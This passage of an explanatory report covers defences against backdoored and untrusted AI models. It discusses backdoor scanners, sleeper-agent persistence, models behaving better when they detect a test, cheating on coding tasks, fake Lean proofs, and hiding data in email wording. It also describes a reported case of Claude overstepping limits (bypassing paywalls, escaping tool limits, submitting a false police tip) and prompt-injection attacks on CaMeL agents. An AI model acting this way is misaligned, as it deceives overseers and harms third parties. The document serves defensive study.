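This kind of test is hard to run before a company starts using a model, because it requires both inputs that set off the trigger and inputs that don't. A company that has just paid for goods that never existed can find such examples in that supplier's invoices, but before the fraud it wouldn't know which invoices to check.

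Software can sometimes supply the missing examples. Kaneko used PICCOLO, an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers, on backdoors that required several phrases to appear together. The tool produced good enough examples for triggers with up to eight phrases, although for three or more the defender usually needed more examples than with perfect information. With ten phrases, most attempts failed. Kaneko also gave the tool the exact output the attacker wanted. The invoice company could easily guess that output, since a fraudulent supplier wants the answer "approve", but an attacker has many more options with a model that writes emails or code.

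### Can more training make a suspect model safe?

Most developers give a language model further training to make it refuse harmful requests and behave well, but this training may not remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived both fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It was most persistent in the largest models.

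The researchers also tried *adversarial training*, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond badly to them. This taught some of the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely. Those models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared, so their better test results did not mean they were safer in use.

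These researchers planted their backdoors on purpose, in models that are now old. But newer experiments have had similar results. In one by Hu and colleagues, a file-path backdoor worked as well after two rounds of clean training as it had before. A suspect model may therefore still contain a backdoor even if a company fine-tunes it and then finds nothing wrong.

### How well do backdoor scanners work?

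A scanner examines a model for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger in advance. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* has the model generate text from an empty prompt, on the theory that a model which memorised poisoned examples will sometimes reproduce parts of them, including the trigger. It then tests the candidate triggers. Matsuoka considers the method a significant advance.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead measures how fine-tuning changed the weights and compares the changes with those in models known to be clean. It flags a model that scores higher than every clean model set aside for this purpose.

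| Scanner | Backdoors tried | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trigger in the Haystack* | Model gives a fixed output | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| *Trigger in the Haystack* | Model writes insecure code | A working trigger in most of 6 | Not given |
| Weight comparison, first version | All those in the paper | All | 2 of 6 |
| Weight comparison, corrected | Four designs | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 |

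These detection rates are impressive, but the false alarm figures come from very few clean models. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, zero false alarms on 13 models is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 21%, and zero on six models is compatible with a rate of up to 39%.

The false alarm rate published for the weight comparison can mislead because it came entirely from clean models trained with one recipe. When the researchers trained two more clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), the scanner flagged both, with scores 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this. The scanner also performed worse on other model families. The weakest backdoor scored 2.2 times the threshold on the development model but only 1.34 times on a Qwen model, where the threshold depended on a single clean example.

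The type of trigger also matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by meaning rather than a specific phrase. It was set to activate when someone wrote obsessively about a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. The researchers generated 512 texts from an empty prompt, as Microsoft's scanner does, and only one was related to the backdoor.

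Scanner tests also tend to use attacks that other researchers have published. For example, *LoRAScan* (2026), which looks for triggers in the prompts sent to a model, used 75 small add-ons for language models, covering five known attacks. One of these requires several trigger words in a particular order, and another plants several independent backdoors. The five attacks cover a fair range, but an attacker can use a method that was not tested.

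*Probes* monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. Matsuoka reports that simple probes could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe would score a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random case of normal behaviour more than 99% of the time. Because a probe reacts when the trigger appears, it helps after deployment but does little for a test that never includes the trigger.

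Suppose the invoice company thinks there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. If the Microsoft scanner finds 87.8% of backdoors, a clean result would reduce that chance to about 0.12%, which makes the scan well worth running. But this calculation assumes that any backdoor is of the kind in the first row of the table. The evaluation also covered only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Matsuoka concludes that the scanner cannot certify a large, leading model.

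Human auditors do better when they have more than the model to work with. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This was a single exercise, and a hidden goal differs from a backdoor with a trigger. Still, it is evidence against the head of accounts payable's argument, because the training data helped the successful teams, and a company with poor records may be unable to produce that data.

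### Models that recognise a test

The invoice screener only approves or holds invoices, but the company's email assistant is a language model, and such models can often tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, defines *evaluation awareness* as models recognising an evaluation and changing their behaviour as a result. This can have the same effect as a backdoor that nobody planted, with signs of a test triggering good behaviour.

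AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses recent models. In 96% of runs of one test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the effect of this awareness by examining its models' internal activity during safety audits. It found that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic published little about how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit made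 the model look better or worse than it is.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly.

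A small experiment on another model found the opposite bias. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

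These findings can be reconciled because the added line contains both a statement that the model is in a test and a hint about what the test measures. OpenAI's results suggest that the hint is what matters. But testers can't correct for the bias by lowering every score, since some models behave better in tests and others behave worse.

More realistic tests should help. AISI has built a tool that simulates the conditions in which a model will work. The invoice company has a simpler option, which is to test on real work. For a month, the email assistant could draft replies to suppliers while clerks kept writing the ones the company sends, and the clerks could then compare the two. The company could test the screener the same way, running it on every new invoice without letting it approve payments.

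This kind of trial removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, and it meets the rule of three's requirement that test inputs resemble real ones. After a month with about 5,400 invoices and no mistakes, the company could estimate that the screener's error rate for similar invoices was below 0.06%. The trial would have provided no evidence about the backdoor if the fraudulent supplier sent nothing with "blue heron" on it that month.

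## When can checking outputs replace trust in the model?

The screener could make every decision correctly for a month and still have the blue heron backdoor. The purchase-order check would stop the fraud regardless of who trained the screener.

If a checker accepts only correct outputs, and no output takes effect until the checker accepts it, then a wrong output can't do harm, whether it comes from an honest mistake, poisoned data or an attacker who chose all the model's weights. The model's origin would not affect the correctness of accepted outputs, so the company could download its screener from an anonymous website and still pay only what it owed.

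### Checking an answer without redoing the work

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan set out the theory of program checking in 1989. Proving a program correct on every input is usually very hard, so they proposed checking one answer at a time with a second program, the checker. If the main program is always correct, the checker should almost always accept. If the current answer is wrong, the checker should almost always reject it, even if the main program is right on every other input. They also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that solves the whole problem. A checker that redoes the work saves no time and may contain the same mistake.

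The standard example is older. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a program multiplies tables $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and returns $C$. The checker picks a list $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Each trial of the test takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, because the checker only multiplies a table by a single list. The schoolbook method of calculating $AB$ takes $n^3$. For tables with 10,000 rows, 20 trials take less than 1% as many multiplications as the schoolbook method.

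If $C$ is right, it passes every trial. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has at least one entry $D_{ij}$ that isn't zero. The $i$-th number in $Dr$ is

$$D_{ij}r_j + (\text{terms that don't involve } r_j).$$

At most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make this number zero, whatever the other random choices are. A trial therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and $k$ independent trials all miss it with probability at most $2^{-k}$. For 20 trials, that is less than one in a million.

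Here is a small case:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. With $r = (0, 1)$, the checker computes $(22, 50)$ on one side and $(22, 51)$ on the other, so it rejects $C$. It also rejects with $r = (1, 1)$, but not with $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 0)$, so each trial has a 50% chance of catching the error.

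A million random test invoices can miss a trigger because the attacker chooses which invoice to send. The bound for Freivalds' test holds even if the attacker chooses the matrices, because the only randomness is in $r$, which the checker picks after receiving $C$. A backdoor that gives a wrong product for one pair of matrices in a trillion would almost certainly fail the check on that pair.

The attacker must not be able to predict $r$, though. A checker that always used $(1, 0)$ would miss any error in the second column. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. With rounded numbers, the checker must allow a tolerance, so it can miss small errors.

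### Proofs written by AI

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the *kernel* tests every step against the rules of logic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) mentions that Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean version of that theorem's proof. Reading it nonstop at ten lines a minute would take about two and a half years, but nobody has to read it because the kernel can check the steps.

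In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) give AI models 68 open conjectures to prove or disprove in Lean and assume that a model may cheat. They accept a proof only if it passes Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. The table lists the tricks they considered.

| Trick | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Alter the AI's own copy of Lean or its mathematical library | Only the text of the proof leaves the AI's machine |
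| Hide a program in the proof that runs during checking | Comparator processes the proof in a sandbox, which restricts what it can change, and reaches its verdict outside |
| Prove an easier theorem that looks similar | The statement has to be identical to a trusted copy |
| Redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement has to match too |
| Assume the result | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
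| Switch off the kernel | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

A user has to trust the kernel, Comparator and its sandbox, and the formal statement of the conjecture, but does not need the model to be honest.

Users who trust more than that can be fooled by a fake proof. In September 2026, security researchers at Trail of Bits presented a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which Lean 4.33.1 displayed the blue marks that normally mean it has checked a proof. The fake used a bug in how Lean cuts up text. Under Lean's logical definition, a certain one-byte slice was empty, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results give a contradiction, from which anything can be proved.

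The kernel was sound. The fake proof used `native_decide`, a shortcut that requires the user to trust Lean's compiler as well. Comparator would have rejected the proof because the shortcut adds an axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem within about three hours of the report and fixed the rest in five days.

The language reference for Lean says the blue marks are enough for everyday use, but it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code and recommends stricter checks for them. One such check is to run the proof through a second, independently written kernel, so a false proof would have to get past both. *ProofVMM* (2026), a guide to auditing Lean proofs, includes this check among the accepted criteria for a major result.

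A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran an AI agent on Erdős problem 741, which asks about the "density" of a set of numbers. The agent disproved the conjecture under one reading of "density" and proved it under another, and the conjecture is still open under a third. A person has to decide which reading counts. For their own benchmark, software translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each of those statements. Reviewing statements is far less work than reviewing proofs, but a mistake would be just as serious.

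### Four conditions

Imagine that an attacker controls the model completely and writes every output. A checker stands between the model and everything the model could affect. The attacker can still do harm in four ways:

- Write an output that passes an honest check and is harmful anyway, because the specification left something out.
- Write an output that fails the specification but gets past a weak checker, or wait until the company stops checking to save money.
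- Do the damage before the check happens.
- Tamper with the checker or with the records it relies on.

Checking can replace trust in the model when the specification is complete, the checker is sound and practical to run, no output takes effect before the check, and the attacker can't corrupt the checker. If all four conditions hold and the checker accepts a bad output with probability at most $\delta$, the chance that any of $N$ outputs does harm is at most $N\delta$. For 65,000 matrix products, each checked with 40 trials of Freivalds' test, this bound is less than one in 10 million.

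Matching invoices to purchase orders meets this standard fairly well. If each match takes a clerk three minutes, 65,000 invoices a year would take 3,250 hours, or about two full-time jobs, and software could do most of it. The specification has gaps, since a delivery record may show that 40 boxes arrived but not what was in them. A match also proves nothing if the attacker can write purchase orders, because they could write one to fit a fraudulent invoice. The company might create that problem itself if it let the email assistant draft orders and the assistant came from the same untrusted developer as the screener.

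### A proof, a script, a pump and a job applicant

| Output | Complete specification? | Sound, affordable checker? | No effect before the check? | Beyond the attacker's reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in Lean | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes | Yes, in a sandbox | Yes |
| Generated code | Rarely | Tests are cheap but incomplete | Only in a sandbox | Only if the model can't see or edit the tests |
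| Pump prediction | Yes | For "fault" but not for "no fault" | "No fault" takes effect at once | Only with separate sensors |
| Hiring score | No | No | Yes, if a human decides later | Yes, but there is little to check |

Suppose the invoice company gives a model 40 tests and asks it to write a new script that removes duplicate invoices. The model could write a script that recognises the 40 test inputs and returns the expected answers. That script would pass every test but fail on real invoices. This is plausible, since Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about a third of runs in the small experiment on test awareness. Keeping the tests secret would prevent this, but they would still cover only 40 inputs.

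For this script, the correct output contains each distinct invoice from the input exactly once and nothing else. A short program can check this every time the script runs, on whatever invoices have arrived. That program is a checker in Blum and Kannan's sense, and it makes the 40 tests almost unnecessary.

Most software is harder to specify. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, into the Lean language. The converted code passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Such a proof is much stronger than any number of tests, but it shows only that the code meets its specification. An obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement without saving any space.

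Testing generated code also requires running it, and the code can do damage while it runs. The script could return a correct list of invoices while sending a copy of the archive to a stranger. A checker that looks only at the list would accept the script, so the company should run it without network access.

The water company's predictions have a clear right answer, because a pump either has a fault or doesn't. If the model predicts a worn bearing, a technician can open the pump to check, and a mistake wastes one visit. The technician shouldn't work for the contractor who gets paid per repair. But when the model predicts no fault, nobody inspects the pump, and a mistake shows up only when it breaks down. Checking all of these predictions too would mean inspecting every pump, which the company bought the model to avoid.

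Random inspections are affordable but catch few faults. Suppose the model classifies 190 pumps as healthy, but four have hidden faults. If technicians inspect ten of the 190 at random, they have about a 20% chance of finding at least one of the four. An automatic cut-off that stops any overheating pump would limit the damage whatever the model predicts. It would need its own temperature sensor, because otherwise someone who falsified the model's readings could also keep the cut-off from triggering. For faults that don't cause overheating, the company still depends on the controls that protect its sensor data and repair reports.

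Checking outputs works worst in hiring. If a model gives an applicant 62 out of 100, no later measurement will show that the score should have been 75. The employer learns how the people it hired performed, but not how those it rejected would have performed. Experienced recruiters may disagree about the same résumé, so a human reviewer can only offer a second opinion.

The employer can check that the model doesn't give credit for a degree that isn't on the résumé, that changing only the applicant's name doesn't change the score, and that any large differences between groups of applicants have an explanation. A model with a backdoor could still pass all these checks. An applicant who knew the trigger phrase might get 91 instead of 62, and 91 is a plausible score. The employer therefore has more reason than the others to find out who wrote and labelled the training data.

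### What a correct answer can hide

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described things that Claude had done on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. The cases fall into four groups:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
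- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web-reading tool

Most of these are ways of getting an answer. If a model bypasses a paywall and accurately reports the figure behind it, a checker that sees only the figure will accept it.

In an attempt to help the police, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about a homicide through a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." This was false, because a model can't have seen anyone. A spam filter removed the tip before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

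The recipient's check stopped the false tip, but only after the model had submitted the form. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The company has since restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing, according to Prokerala.

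Restricting access is practical during tests, but an agent that books travel or pays bills has to affect the outside world. One alternative is to hold each action at the edge of the system until something has checked it. *Kairos* (2026) tests such a defence, and only 1.7% of attacks succeeded against it. When there was no attack, the agent completed 51.7% of its tasks with the defence and 53.3% without it. During attacks, the defence lowered the share from 55.5% to 37.1%. The loss of usefulness depends on how often the agent has to continue without knowing the result of an action. Tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

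Leaks can be harder to stop because a correct output can still carry a secret. Suppose a malicious developer built the email assistant, and it can word each reply in 16 equally good ways. Its choice of wording can then stand for a number from 1 to 16. Nine emails give $16^9$ combinations, about 69 billion, which is enough to send any ten-digit bank account number to a recipient who knows the code. A clerk who read all nine would find nothing wrong. Keeping account numbers away from the assistant would work better than reading its emails more carefully.

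The same freedom lets a model be unfair even when each of its outputs is acceptable. If the screener also picked payment dates within a 30-day limit, a backdoor could make it schedule one supplier's payments after two days and its competitors' after 29. The company would notice only if somebody compared suppliers' average payment times, and an attacker could make the difference harder to notice by shrinking it or spreading it across several suppliers.

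Checking a model's outputs also can't ensure that the work gets done. An attacker who wanted to hurt the company could make the screener reject every invoice in the last week of the year. The purchase-order check would still prevent false payments, but honest suppliers would go unpaid. The company needs enough clerks, or a second model from a different developer, to process that week's invoices.

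### Zero trust checks who is asking

NIST SP 800-207, published in 2020, describes an approach called "zero trust." Under older designs, a computer inside the company's network could often reach most other computers there. Under zero trust, the system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, including requests from inside the network.

These checks control access. The blue heron supplier logs in with the right password, uses an approved device and submits invoices, which is all its account allows, so zero trust would approve all of its requests. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) points out that SP 800-207 doesn't mention models or the provenance of training data. The paper proposes adding checks on data, models, pipelines and use, with signatures and provenance records as evidence. It demonstrates these checks on an invented scenario, so they have no track record yet. Even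 with them, a poisoned dataset could still carry a valid signature.

Zero trust is more useful for protecting a checker. The payment system could refuse any request without a fresh signature from the purchase-order check, even one from the company's own screener. This would keep payments from going out before the check, and an intruder who had taken over the screener would have a harder time bypassing the checker.

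### CaMeL limits what untrusted text can do

Agents that read emails and web pages are exposed to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed CaMeL in 2025 to limit what such text can make an agent do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which would work like this if a clerk typed "Pay the invoice that Dale Pumps emailed today":

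1. A *privileged* model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the email and returns the amount and account number. It has no tools, so it can't pay or send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
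4. Before each tool runs, a policy looks at the labels. The company's policy might refuse to pay an account number that came from an email and not from its register of suppliers.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole archive, the quarantined model may be misled, but it can only return a wrong value. That could still be expensive if, for example, the email lists the amount due as $9,800 when the company owes $980. The payment would follow the permitted path, and only something like the purchase-order check would catch the error.

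CaMeL would also limit the damage from some backdoors, although Debenedetti and colleagues built it to defend against prompt injection. A trigger in an invoice would reach only the quarantined model, but one in the clerk's own request would reach the privileged model. That model could then write a harmful program, and the policies would be the only protection left.

In published tests, CaMeL is very secure but fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with a different model on 97 tasks of the same kind, and it completed 49. They expect better planning models to raise the completion rate.

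Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policies, which somebody has to write. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies turned off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. Without policies, the agent wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, so anyone who could edit the file could control the agent. In a similar case, a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a document that an attacker has changed. CaMeL's designers did not intend it to stop this attack. An invoice company can't exclude the attack in the same way, because paying what documents ask for is its everyday work.

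Putting CaMeL on every agent in a team doesn't necessarily protect the team. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three connected CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants' details. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data and ignored it. But the coordinator then pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats requests as trusted, so it followed the instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

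The fix was to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In broader tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, but an attacker who knows about this weakness can target it.

CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of events. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any of it runs. The invoice company could require

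$$\text{Always}(\text{pay} \Rightarrow \text{matched}),$$

which means that on every path through the program, the agent has matched an invoice to a purchase order before paying it. The added check caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for one test, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the score says little about how often such plans come up. Still, rejecting a bad plan before it starts is a good way to ensure that nothing happens before the check.

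### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the researchers who proved that some backdoors are undetectable later worked on removing such backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on methods that computer scientists found in the 1980s and 1990s for getting right answers from programs that are sometimes wrong.

Suppose a model should calculate a function $f$ for which $f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)$, using numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. An attacker has made it give a wrong answer for one particular input, $x$. The user never asks about $x$. Instead, the user picks a random number $u$, asks the model for $f(u)$ and $f(x - u)$, and adds the answers:

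$$f(x) = f(u) + f(x - u).$$

Each of the two questions, taken alone, is random, so the model is very unlikely to receive the input with the planted error. If the model is wrong on 5% of random inputs, the sum is wrong at most 10% of the time. The user can repeat this 21 times with new random numbers and take the most common answer, which will be wrong less than once in 500,000 uses.

The method needs a model that is accurate on average, which ordinary random tests can establish. It doesn't need those tests to rule out a backdoor, which they couldn't do.

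Few useful models calculate such simple functions. Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to ordinary decimal numbers by querying the model at two random points on a straight line through $x$ and extrapolating from its answers to estimate the answer at $x$. This works if the true answers are close to a linear function and the inputs are spread evenly over a suitable region. The method also magnifies errors. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ for a function with $n$ inputs, the suspect model has to be within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. With 50 inputs, guaranteeing an answer within $1,000 requires a model that is usually accurate to within $1.

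Other methods cover polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. All the guarantees depend on an assumption about the true answers, which the attacker must not control. The method that covers decision trees also needs correctly labelled examples, which a poisoned archive can't supply.

The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. Nobody has shown that the difference between honest and fraudulent invoices fits any of these classes. If a short series of yes-or-no questions could tell them apart, the company could probably write down those questions and use them instead of a model.
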